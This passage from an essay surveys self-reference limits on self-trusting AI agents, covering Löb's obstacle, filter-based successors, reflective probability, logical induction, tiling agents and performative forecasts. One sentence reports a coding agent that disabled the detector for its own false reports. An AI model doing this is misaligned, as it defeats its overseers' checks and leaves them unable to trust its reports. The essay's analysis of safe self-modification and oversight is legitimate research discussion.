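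The agent reasons that if it waits, then in the next second it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Because it trusts its proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed in either case, so it can wait. One second later it is in the same situation and reaches the same conclusion, so it never presses the button.

This is the procrastination paradox. The agent's reasoning is a vicious regress, because its justification for waiting at each moment relies on a later moment, and there is no last one. A deadline would end the regress, since at the last second the agent could not prove that waiting was fine.

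An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't complete the second case because it can't assume its own proofs are correct, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how set theory avoids the paradox, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the same dilemma, in which the strongest forms of self-trust are inconsistent and weaker forms can lead to endless delay. Marcello's waterfall has this problem, as does a system that replaces proofs with probabilities, which the next section covers.

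Discounting is one way to discourage delay. Suppose pressing the button after *t* seconds is worth 1/2^*t*. Pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 1/2, so no correct proof can show that waiting is at least as good.

Discounting also brings utility within reach of Fallenstein's endless list of systems. Let γₜ be the weight of time *t*, with all the weights adding up to a finite number, and let *u*ₜ(*a*) be the utility, between 0 and 1, that action *a* yields at time *t*. "Action *a* is at least as good as the fallback *b*" is then equivalent to the following statement for all times *M* and *N*:

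Σ_{t≤N} γₜ*u*ₜ(*a*) + Σ_{t>N} γₜ ≥ Σ_{t≤M} γₜ*u*ₜ(*b*).

The left side adds up the utility of *a* until time *N* and assumes the best possible outcome after that. If the utilities and weights are computable fractions, a program can check each case, so the statement has the form that the systems in the list can guarantee. But the agent must give less and less weight to later times, so a disaster in the distant future gets almost none.

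### A number about which the agent knows nothing

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also describes parametric polymorphism (called model polymorphism in later work), a construction by Fallenstein that lets parent and successor use the same system. The system contains a symbol *k* that stands for some whole number, and the agent doesn't know which. Its special axiom is that if *k* is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement φ about *k*, then φ is true with *k* − 1 in place of *k*.

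Suppose each agent acts only with a proof that its action keeps the world safe for *k* steps. The parent knows that the successor will have such a proof when it acts, one step from now. If *k* is greater than 0, the parent can conclude from the axiom that the world will stay safe for *k* − 1 steps after that, or *k* steps from now. If *k* is 0, there is nothing to prove. So the parent can approve a successor that uses the same system if the parent's own first step is safe.

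We can show that the system is consistent by induction on *k*. When *k* is 0, the special axiom is vacuously true, so everything the system proves is true. Now suppose that everything the system proves is true when *k* is *n*. When *k* is *n* + 1, the axiom is exactly this statement, so it is true, and so are the theorems. The theorems are therefore true for every value of *k*, and we can conclude from outside the system that the agents are safe for any number of steps.

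This construction also avoids procrastination. If the agent had to prove that the button would get pressed within *k* steps, it would have to press the button immediately, because *k* might be 0.

However, it is unclear what *k* would mean to a real agent, or what it would be like to believe the axiom. The trust also extends only to goals that can be cut off after *k* steps. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent trusts its later versions only because they are later, so it cannot trust a copy about the decision it faces now.

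Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented this approach in 2015 in HOL4, a program for writing and checking proofs. They built a model of HOL4's logic inside that same logic and, for a given statement φ, derived "if φ has a proof, then φ". This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the derivation assumes the existence of an extremely large infinite set, which the logic's own axioms don't provide. Parametric polymorphism required an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions. The implementation showed that a machine can carry out the reasoning in full detail, but the trust still comes from axioms that people added. Creighton (2019) notes in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, an interview with Kumar, that researchers can study such technical problems without first settling what is morally right.

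### Consistency one proof at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov questions whether Gödel's second theorem prevents a system from proving its own consistency. The theorem concerns a single formula, which states that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov argues that we can also state consistency as a series of claims, one for each text, that the text is not a proof of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic proves every claim in the series. It also proves that a certain program, given any text, produces a proof of the claim about that text. Artemov regards this as Peano arithmetic proving its own consistency.

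The program works because any given proof contains finitely many formulas, so there is a limit to how complicated they are. Peano arithmetic can't define truth for all its formulas, but it can define truth for formulas up to any fixed level of complexity. It can therefore prove that if the given text is a proof, every line in it is true, and so its last line isn't 0 = 1.

The mathematics is correct, and whether the series deserves the name "consistency" is a philosophical question. The timing of the proofs matters for the agent. If the successor shows the parent a purported proof D that an action is safe, the parent can check D without any self-trust, and if D is valid, the parent has proved the same thing. But the parent has to decide whether to build the successor before the successor has written any proofs, so it needs one statement that covers all of them. This is the same gap as in the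 hydra game, where Peano arithmetic has a proof for each height but no single proof for all heights.

We could give the agent a new rule that lets it accept a general statement whenever it has proved that every case has a proof. With this rule it could prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic. But Peano arithmetic with the rule is a stronger system, and the agent would need to vouch for successors that also use the rule, so it would face the original problem again. Artemov's argument therefore supports keeping the parent in place to check each proof as it arrives, but it doesn't justify handing over control.

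### Keeping the same filter

A parent can drop the requirement to prove its successor safe and instead require a proof that the successor keeps the same filter. Suppose that every action of the agent passes through a small program that blocks anything without a valid proof of safety. The parent can easily prove this:

> If my filter lets through only safe actions, then my successor, which has the same filter, will take only safe actions.

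The people who built the first agent assume that the filter is sound because they trust the proof system, so the parent doesn't have to show this in its proof. If every agent in the series follows the rule, the last one has the same filter as the first, no matter how many agents there are or how much the rest of their code differs. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because no agent has to prove that its own proof system is sound.

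Sometimes the agent can even prove the premise. For example, the controller in an earlier section, which never opened a valve past 50 percent, is a filter that checks only a number, so its safety follows from its code and does not depend on whether anyone's proofs are correct.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a current version of this design. A language model or a person proposes a change to a running system and supplies a proof, and a small trusted checker decides whether to admit the change. One example is a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs) in which each level can modify the rules of the level below. Each change requires a proof, checked by Lean, that everything that worked before still gives the same result. The checker accepted a rule that treats a number in the position of a function as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives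 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

In Amin's tower the admission rules can change too, but only with the approval of the level above. This makes the design much more flexible than a single frozen filter, but the system still has to trust something throughout, in this case the Lean checker.

The main drawback is that the agents can't replace the trusted part with a better one or adopt stronger axioms unless people approve the change, as they approved the original filter. The guarantee also covers only actions that pass through the filter, and "safe" has to mean something that a proof can establish. A commenter on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) asked whether researchers could accept a "fixed meta level" of this kind and still let the rest of the AI become very powerful. Accepting this limit seems reasonable for a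 first generation of systems that people still supervise, but less attractive for a system that is supposed to improve every part of itself without human involvement.

### Old notes and identical copies

The filter doesn't solve every problem of self-trust. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes an agent that proves a difficult statement X and writes X in a notebook because its memory is full. When it reads the note a week later, it can conclude that it once proved X, and so that X is provable (□X). But it can't infer X from □X, so it has to prove X again.

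Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on □X, □□X and so on as if each were X, without adding □X → X to its beliefs. This solves the notebook problem, but it doesn't help an agent that sees another agent act and knows only that the other must have had a proof with some number of boxes. To act on this, the first agent would have to prove which number it was.

Trusting a copy is even harder. An agent may face a decision that takes a lot of computation and see that an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, has already chosen action *a*. The agent can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions. Choosing *a* without redoing the computation would save time, but neither the waterfall nor parametric polymorphism allows this.

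A reader of the report doubted that agents should rely on copies of themselves. If they could, somebody might correctly tell an agent that it was about to take action *a*. The agent would conclude that *a* must be safe, since it takes only safe actions, and then take it. The same reasoning would apply to any action. The author responded by requiring that the copy either made the decision on its own or imitated another copy in a chain that ends with one that did. This ensures that some agent has actually verified the action.

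### Claims that come true because a system accepts them

Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, claim that Löb's theorem creates a similar danger for AI policies. According to their Theorem 3.7, a policy that can prove "if I endorse φ, then φ is true" will endorse φ. They warn that someone could choose a risky φ that comes true only because the policy endorses it.

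The theorem is Löb's, with "endorse" in place of "prove", and it holds for any policy whose endorsements satisfy the three facts about □. The paper's proof of it is wrong. It derives "if □φ, then □φ", which is true of every statement, and concludes □φ, but the same reasoning would give □φ for every φ. It then goes from □φ to φ by using the converse of the first fact. That step is correct for a system that proves only true statements, but the first fact doesn't justify it. The proof given earlier in this section is correct.

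The danger is real in some designs. Let φ be "the floodgates will open", and suppose that a policy goes through all proofs in T and endorses whatever they prove. The policy is connected to a machine that opens the floodgates if the policy endorses φ. From the code of both programs, T proves that if φ has a proof in T, the policy will endorse φ and the floodgates will open. T therefore proves □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ. The policy eventually finds the proof and endorses φ, and the machine opens the floodgates.

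But the policy correctly predicted that the floodgates would open. The designers made the mistake of letting a prediction trigger the event without checking whether the event was desirable.

Alpay and Alakkad's own example of a claim to certify, "this model is safe", is different because endorsing it doesn't usually make the model safer. The policy therefore can't prove that its endorsement would make the claim true unless it can already prove that the model is safe. Löb's theorem won't make a sound checker issue a false certificate. The argument also doesn't apply directly to language models, because they don't endorse everything that follows from what they have endorsed. Later sections return to self-fulfilling forecasts and agents that use Löb's theorem to cooperate.

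### Would a real system act only on proofs?

Nobody has built a capable AI that acts only on proofs, and Fallenstein and Soares call it unrealistic to assume one. Researchers disagree about whether the obstacle matters even so.

When Yudkowsky announced the 2013 paper, he argued that this work matters because self-modification should not add a new risk of catastrophic failure each time. If each of 1,000 modifications has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent. Testing leaves some risk each time, while a proof leaves none if its axioms are true. Computer chips are predictable enough for proofs about code to apply to them. Yudkowsky agreed that a realistic AI would look very different from the model. He compared the work to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power, which is far from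 building a chess computer but shows that one understands the game.

A reader replied that there might be 10¹⁰ equally likely models of a self-improving AI, so work on one of them would probably be irrelevant, and it would be better to wait until people knew what advanced AI looked like. Yudkowsky answered that a first formal model is useful even if it is wrong, because people can then state exactly what it lacks.

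Another objection is that programmers already verify software without any self-trust. Tools can group a program's possible states into finitely many classes and check every transition between the classes, and a parent could build only successors that such tools can handle. This is a good answer for a successor the parent understands, but it is less convincing for the millionth generation, whose designers are far more capable than the first agent. To vouch for that generation in advance, the first agent must argue that safe agents build only safe agents, which requires confidence in their reasoning.

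The safety researcher Paul Christiano makes the fullest case against the obstacle's importance, in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He observes that people trust their own judgement to the extent that it has been reliable, not because of an axiom, and treat it as evidence that new information can overturn. An AI could do the same. When considering whether to build a successor B, it would estimate how good the world would be if B existed. If it is as good at this as people are, it will judge B about as well as they would, without needing a special rule for trusting successors.

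Christiano also doubts that there would be many dangerous modifications. Ten improvements of 30 percent each multiply a system's efficiency by more than 13, and by then the original design is obsolete. He therefore expects tens of important changes, not billions. Old versions can monitor new ones, and he thinks errors that change a system's goals and also hide their own effects are rare. Any remaining problem could be left to AIs with human-level reasoning.

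The self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 give each side some support. They rely on tests, as Christiano expected, and Srikanth and colleagues' research agent kept only a handful of rewrites. But Zhang and colleagues' coding agent disabled the detector for its false reports, so a modification can defeat the test meant to catch it, even without an outside attacker. Neither result shows that proofs would work better for such systems, because nobody knows how to state "reports honestly" as a theorem about a language model.

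Christiano's argument does show that Löb's theorem is no barrier to self-improvement in general. The theorem is an obstacle for an agent that demands certainty from its own proof system, which an agent that weighs evidence doesn't do. But that doesn't mean the agent is justified in trusting its successors. The button example is a reason for caution, since it requires only that the agent trust its later reasoning, and Fallenstein and Soares point out that the same problem recurs in a system that uses probabilities.

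Recent research on "tiling" agents, which approve copies of themselves, has moved in the same direction. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave them that name because each agent builds a similar one, and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attributes the difficulties of the logical version to Löb's theorem. It credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents approve their copies. The paper sketches results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Under this approach, an agent judges that changing itself would not be expected to help, instead of proving that its successor is safe.

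### The verdicts

| Argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Löbian obstacle (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff) | Dissolved at a price | Löb's theorem rules out the direct proof. An agent can still approve endless successors if it accepts limited goals, unusual axioms or a filter that it can't replace by itself. |
| Unlimited self-trust (the procrastination paradox) | Goes through | A proof system that includes the whole self-trust schema is inconsistent, and an agent that relies on it can put off its task forever. |
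| Self-fulfilling endorsements (Alpay and Alakkad) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | The policy must endorse everything it can prove, and its endorsement must bring the claim about. Even then, the claim is true. |

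## Can an agent trust its own judgement if it deals in probabilities?

An agent that acts only on proofs can't assume in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that weighs evidence gives most statements a probability, and it could estimate its own reliability in the same way. To do that, it must be able to describe its own beliefs and ask whether they are true. A theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s seems to rule this out.

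### Tarski's theorem

Take a language that can describe arithmetic, so that it can refer to its own sentences by their code numbers. A truth predicate for this language would be a formula True that satisfies

True('φ') ↔ φ

for every sentence φ, where 'φ' is the code number of φ. The method that lets a program contain its own text also produces a liar sentence G, which is equivalent to "not True('G')". Putting G in the place of φ gives True('G') ↔ not True('G'). This is a contradiction, so the language has no truth predicate.

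The objection to AI is that a system can't express in its own language whether its beliefs are true, so it can't assess them. In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) uses Tarski's theorem and related results to argue that reasoning systems have permanent logical limits, however large they get. He also proves that each enlargement eventually adds less, but this result doesn't depend on Tarski's theorem. If the share of tasks a system can solve never falls as it grows and can't exceed 100 percent, the gains must shrink towards zero, whether the share is approaching 100 percent or 40 percent.

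There are two traditional responses to Tarski. One is to discuss the truth of a language only in a second, richer language, whose own truth must be discussed in a third. The other is to leave some sentences, such as the liar, undefined, meaning neither true nor false. According to the 2013 draft excerpted by MIRI, a language with undefined sentences can't express which ones they are, and many useful statements about the language itself become undefined too.

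### A language that contains its own probabilities

That draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, proposes a third response. A language can contain a symbol for the probabilities that an agent assigns to the language's sentences, even though it can't contain its own truth predicate.

P(φ) is the probability that the agent actually assigns to φ, and P('φ') is the agent's own name for that number. The probabilities must be coherent, meaning that theorems get 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ).

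We might also want the agent to know its probabilities exactly, so that if P(φ) is 0.7, it is certain that P('φ') = 0.7. This is impossible. Let H be the sentence "my probability for H is below one half". If P(H) were below one half, the agent would be certain of that and therefore certain of H, so P(H) would be 1. If P(H) were one half or more, the agent would be certain that H is false, so P(H) would be 0. No value works, because the probability the agent should give H jumps from 1 to 0 when P(H) reaches one half.

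Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for slightly less. Their reflection principle requires, for every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*:

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P('φ') < *b*) = 1.

The agent is now certain that its probability for a sentence lies in any interval with the actual value strictly inside, but it need not be certain of the exact value. For H, every value except one half still leads to a contradiction. At one half, the agent is certain that P('H') lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001. It gives probability one half to the value being just below one half, which is the same as giving H probability one half. The strict inequalities prevent the contradiction. If they allowed equality, we could set both *a* and *b* to one half, and the agent would be certain that H is false.

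A fixed-point theorem shows that such probabilities exist. For any coherent assignment P, list all the true statements of the form *a* < P('φ') < *b*, and let F(P) be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of everything on the list. We need an assignment P that belongs to F(P). Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to functions that map a point to a set, guarantees one under certain conditions. One condition is that membership is preserved in limits. Strictness matters again here, because if a sequence of assignments approaches P, and P(φ) lies strictly between *a* and *b*, then the later assignments also put φ between *a* and *b*. A claim such as "the probability is at least one half" can be false of every assignment in the sequence but true of the limit.

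### What the reflection principle leaves out

The proof doesn't provide a way to compute the probabilities. The agent is also wrong about its own probability for the sentence K, "my probability for K is below 1". If P(K) were below 1, the agent would be certain that P('K') is below some number smaller than 1, so it would be certain of K, and P(K) would be 1. P(K) must therefore be 1, so the agent is certain that its probability for K is below 1, which is false.

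Although the agent satisfies the reflection principle, it can't be certain of it as a general rule either. If it were certain of both the principle and the coherence of its own probabilities, it could reason as follows: "Suppose my probability for K is below 1. By the principle, I am then certain that it is below 1, which is what K says. So my probability for K is 1."

Benja Fallenstein found a stranger consequence, which *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* sets out. The agent is certain that P('K') is below 1, and also that it is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. Ordinary probability theory is countably additive, which lets us combine this infinite list of certainties into one, so the agent is certain that P('K') falls short of 1 by an infinitely small amount. The axioms of arithmetic allow such amounts only in "non-standard" number systems, which have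 extra whole numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and the rest. The agent therefore gives probability zero to the whole numbers being just the ordinary ones.

The same page shows that we can avoid this by giving up countable additivity. Imagine picking a whole number at random so that each number has probability zero. The result is certain to exceed any given number, but no number exceeds them all. With probabilities of this kind, the agent can be certain of each item on an infinite list without being certain of the whole list. A version of the reflection principle then holds for the ordinary numbers. However, the agent often can't conclude that a claim holds for all cases from its certainty about each one, which is a serious loss if it needs to be sure that no successor will ever do harm.

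The reflection principle also doesn't prevent endless delay. An agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed at some time can still put it off forever. Let Bₜ be the statement that someone presses the button at second *t* or later, and suppose the agent at second *t* presses it exactly when P(Bₜ₊₁) is below 1. If P(Bₜ) were below 1, P(Bₜ₊₁) would be too, since Bₜ₊₁ implies Bₜ. By the reflection principle, the agent would be certain that P(Bₜ₊₁) is below 1, and so certain that someone presses at second *t*. But then P(Bₜ) would be 1, a contradiction. So P(Bₜ) is 1 for every *t*, and nobody ever presses the button. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a similar failure for agents that use reflective oracles, which grew out of Christiano's logic.

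The principle also doesn't lead to sensible choices. Suppose option B pays $5, and option A pays $10 unless the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 0.1" is true. This self-reference leads the agent to give the sentence probability 0.1, so A should be worth $9. But suppose the agent is certain that it will choose B. The principle doesn't restrict what an agent expects in a case to which it gives probability zero, so the agent may expect that the sentence would be true if it chose A, and that A would pay nothing. It therefore chooses B, as it predicted.

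The reflection principle answers Tarski's objection, but it isn't enough to let an agent trust a successor. *How to express self-referential probability* takes a rival approach and assigns some sentences only a range of probabilities. For a sentence like the liar, the range may be everything from 0 to 1, which is safe but gives the agent no information.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

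Christiano and colleagues' agent is certain of every theorem from the start, which no real reasoner could be. Ordinary probability theory has this problem too, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit needs another way to assign probabilities.

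*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 percent. Prices change every day, while a slow process keeps proving theorems. Each trader who buys and sells shares is a program that computes its strategy in polynomial time.

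If φ costs 30 cents and "not φ" costs 50, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of receiving $1, without knowing what φ means. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a series of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such prices. On day *n* it combines the first *n* traders on a list of all efficient traders into one. It limits how much each can lose and gives those further down the list less weight, so that the total possible loss is finite. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.

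The algorithm then looks for prices at which the combined trader can't profit. It raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that there are prices this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain. A program can't always find those prices exactly, so the algorithm searches for prices close enough that the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day *n*. The gains over all days add up to no more than $1.

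Brouwer's theorem applies only because every trader's purchases must vary continuously with the price. If a trader could buy the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, no price would be stable.

With continuous traders, the prices settle. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day *n* is below 80 cents". If the price is 70 cents, χₙ is true and buyers gain 30 cents a share. If the price is 90 cents, χₙ is false and sellers keep all of it. If errors this large kept recurring, a simple trader could make unlimited profits, so the price has to approach 80 cents. For the version with 50 percent, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains that no polynomial-time method can tell whether the next price will be slightly above or below the threshold. As with the reflection principle, the reasoner knows its own probability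 approximately but can't tell which side of the threshold it is on. Unlike the probabilities in the reflection principle, these prices are computable.

### Trust in later beliefs

A logical inductor also trusts its later probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability it gives a sentence φ today approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to give φ later. If it thinks it is equally likely to end up at 0.9 or at 0.3, it should be at about 0.6 now.

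Their self-trust theorem is stronger. Roughly, it states that

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*,

where E_now is today's expectation and ≳ means "at least, up to an error that shrinks to zero". Told only that it will later consider φ more than 95 percent likely, the reasoner now gives φ at least about 95 percent, even if φ seems unlikely today.

Taken literally, this formula is false for some sentences. Let φ be "my later probability for φ will be below one half". Given that the later probability is one half or more, φ is certainly false, and the reasoner would be wrong to trust its later self. The exact theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition with a weight *w*, which is 0 when the later probability is at most *p* and rises continuously to 1 slightly above *p*:

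E_now(𝟙(φ) · *w*) ≳ *p* · E_now(*w*).

Here 𝟙(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. With this weight, the reasoner trusts its later judgement wherever a tiny change in the later probability makes no difference. But it can still expect to do better than its later self on a sentence that depends on the probability's exact value.

This is a probabilistic counterpart of the self-trust schema, which a consistent proof system can't contain in full. Logical inductors don't avoid that result for proofs. For any computable function *f*, a logical inductor built on Peano arithmetic eventually becomes nearly certain that no proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols leads to a contradiction. But its probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent, with no limit on the length of proofs, doesn't converge to 1.

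### The costs

These guarantees concern only the long run. A logical inductor's prices could be nonsense for the first million days and still satisfy the criterion.

We also can't calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could tell us, for every sentence and every level such as 99 percent, a day after which the price must stay above that level if the sentence is a theorem. We could then find out whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a day on which the price was too low for a theorem. One of these searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence with no proof settles below $1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems. The final prices are therefore only limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses converge to them but we can't always tell how close the current guess is.

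Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's running time as "abysmal" and don't intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which nobody can run but which has influenced practical methods. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as an answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to unproved statements.

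The algorithm doesn't choose actions or what to think about either, and nobody can direct it to concentrate on a particular problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture. It also isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a statement it has already refuted were true. An agent needs such answers when it considers an action it can prove it won't take, as with the agent that was certain it would choose the $5.

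### From trusting beliefs to approving successors

An agent can trust all its later beliefs and still want to change what it will do. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that decides based on what it has just seen will refuse. Before the toss, that agent would therefore prefer to rewrite itself so that it pays on heads.

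Demski and colleagues' 2025 theorems about agents that approve copies of themselves avoid this by using updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. The first theorem is about an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. If the outcome depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, the agent doesn't need to modify itself, because it can behave from the start as the modified agent would. The theorem is true but shows little about trust, because the agent never has to rely on a later decision that it hasn't already worked out.

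An agent that makes one decision at a time does have to rely on later decisions, and it can get stuck making the worse choice. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of the first choice. Green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its other choice is red, red has an expected payoff of $4 and green $2, so it picks red. It would do better to rewrite itself to always pick green. The second theorem assumes that such traps don't occur. Demski and colleagues themselves call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

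Their third theorem is meant to derive trust from how the agent reasons. Its main assumption is that the agent expects the action a joint calculation later recommends to turn out at least as well as any particular action it could commit to now. The theorem covers only modifications that change a single response and don't cause further modifications. This excludes the successor that matters most for safety, a newly designed system that goes on to build others.

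These theorems don't account for limited computing power. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* looks for conditions under which an agent with a logical inductor's beliefs would approve its successors. One condition is that the expected value of "whatever action I take" equals the expected value of the action the agent actually takes. A logical inductor probably satisfies this, because traders would profit from any lasting difference. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports only a "limited tiling result" for decision-making based on logical induction and hopes to improve on it considerably.

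*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a more recent manuscript, tries to extend Demski and colleagues' third theorem to such agents. It observes that the original assumption requires an agent to know the value of its later action without knowing which action that will be. It allows an error of size ε in this assumption and shows that self-modification can then look at most ε better than not self-modifying. It argues that the average error falls to zero as the agent learns from repeated decisions.

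An average is a weak guarantee here. Suppose the agent strongly prefers to rewrite itself on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and never otherwise. By day one million this has happened only six times, so the average is tiny. But the first rewrite might have removed the safeguards for good, and the theorem doesn't cover the agent that results. The manuscript also requires the agent to face the same choices repeatedly, with stable payoffs, and one version requires it to explore. But an agent may build a more capable successor only once. The other conditions include the same limit on modifications. They also include independence between the agent's beliefs about different decisions, unless it accepts a weaker standard of success or has to explore.

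Nobody has yet proved that an agent with limited computing power, making a single decision with lasting consequences, will approve a more capable successor whose actions it can't predict. The difficulty now lies in estimating the results of actions the agent won't take, coordinating decisions made at different times, and learning fast enough for the guarantees to matter, rather than in Tarski's or Löb's theorem.

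### The verdicts

| Argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI can't represent whether its beliefs are true (Tarski) | Dissolved at a price | The language still can't define its own truth. It can contain its own probabilities if the agent knows them only approximately. |
| Exact knowledge of one's own probabilities | Goes through | A sentence about its own probability leaves no consistent value. |
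| Trust in one's later beliefs | Dissolved at a price | Logical inductors have it in the long run, at enormous computing cost and with exceptions for sentences that depend on an exact threshold. |
| Diminishing returns (Majumdar) | Not a self-reference argument | Gains shrink because the share of solved tasks can't exceed 100 percent. |
| Approving successors under limited computing power | Not a self-reference argument | The existing theorems assume away much of the problem of choosing actions, and no diagonal argument shows that it is unsolvable. |

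## Can a forecast be correct if people act on it?

An oracle AI only answers questions or makes forecasts, so it looks safer than an AI that acts. But people act on its answers, so an answer can change the event it describes. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which AI predictions about people's behaviour changed that behaviour. A human expert's predictions had a stronger effect.

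Researchers call such forecasts performative. A forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true because people heard it, and self-defeating if it fails because people heard it. The objection to oracle AI is that a contrary enough audience makes every forecast self-defeating, just as the program Contrary made every verdict of its checker wrong.

### Scriven's contrarian

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that some people are unpredictable even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret. His argument concerns a chooser who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, has all the predictor's information, and can work out what it implies before choosing. If the information implied that the chooser would turn left, the chooser would turn right. So the information implies either a false prediction or none at all. Scriven adds that a computer could easily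 be programmed to behave this way.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that the argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, and the chooser has to repeat the predictor's work, so each may need more computing power than the other has. If the chooser can carry out a million steps, a predictor with many millions can follow the chooser's whole calculation, and the chooser runs out of steps before discovering the prediction. If the chooser can carry out more steps than the predictor, the predictor never reaches a prediction.

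For every predictor there may be a chooser it can't predict, but that doesn't mean there is one chooser that no predictor can predict. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't fix the argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever finish.

The reply is convincing, but it works only for an oracle that keeps its forecasts secret, because the chooser can read a published forecast without having to calculate it.

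### Three ways a crowd can respond

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them wrong, as recounted in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and a paper by Herbert Simon from the same year answered this argument with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

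Let *r*(*p*) be the true chance of an event after everyone has heard the forecast *p*. The forecast is correct if *r*(*p*) = *p*. If *r* is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast (see the first section).

Suppose warnings of a flu outbreak persuade people to get vaccinated, so that after a forecast of *p* the chance of an outbreak is *r*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.6*p*. Solving *p* = 0.9 − 0.6*p* gives a correct forecast of 0.5625. A forecaster who faces the same situation repeatedly can approach this forecast by announcing the chance that resulted last time. If the first forecast is 0.9, the next three are 0.36, 0.684 and about 0.49, and each forecast is 40 percent closer to 0.5625 than the one before.

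A bank run works differently, because fear of a run makes people withdraw their money. Let *r*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Setting this equal to *p* and rearranging gives

*p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0,

so forecasts of 0, one half and 1 are all correct. The middle one is fragile. Announcing 0.4 gives a chance of 0.352, and announcing that gives 0.284, so repeated forecasts fall towards 0. If they start slightly above one half, they rise towards 1.

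A response that jumps downwards may have no correct forecast. This happens with the drivers in the first section, who all stay at home once the forecast of a traffic jam reaches one half. Scriven used a jump of this kind against Simon. Suppose a candidate would get 52 percent of the vote, but loses 5 points if a published forecast has him winning. A forecast of 52 percent then leads to 47 percent, and a forecast of 47 leads to 52. A bandwagon effect, in which voters flock to the expected winner, doesn't cause this problem, though Scriven thought it did. If a candidate would get 48 percent, but gains 5 points when the forecast has him winning, forecasts of 48 and 53 are both correct. More generally, a theorem of Knaster and Tarski guarantees a correct forecast whenever *r* never falls as *p* rises, even if *r* has jumps.

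A person who always does the opposite of what is forecast is an extreme case of a downward jump. Crowds are often easier to forecast because people react at different thresholds, which smooths the overall response, but that response can still be discontinuous. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

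### Being right on average

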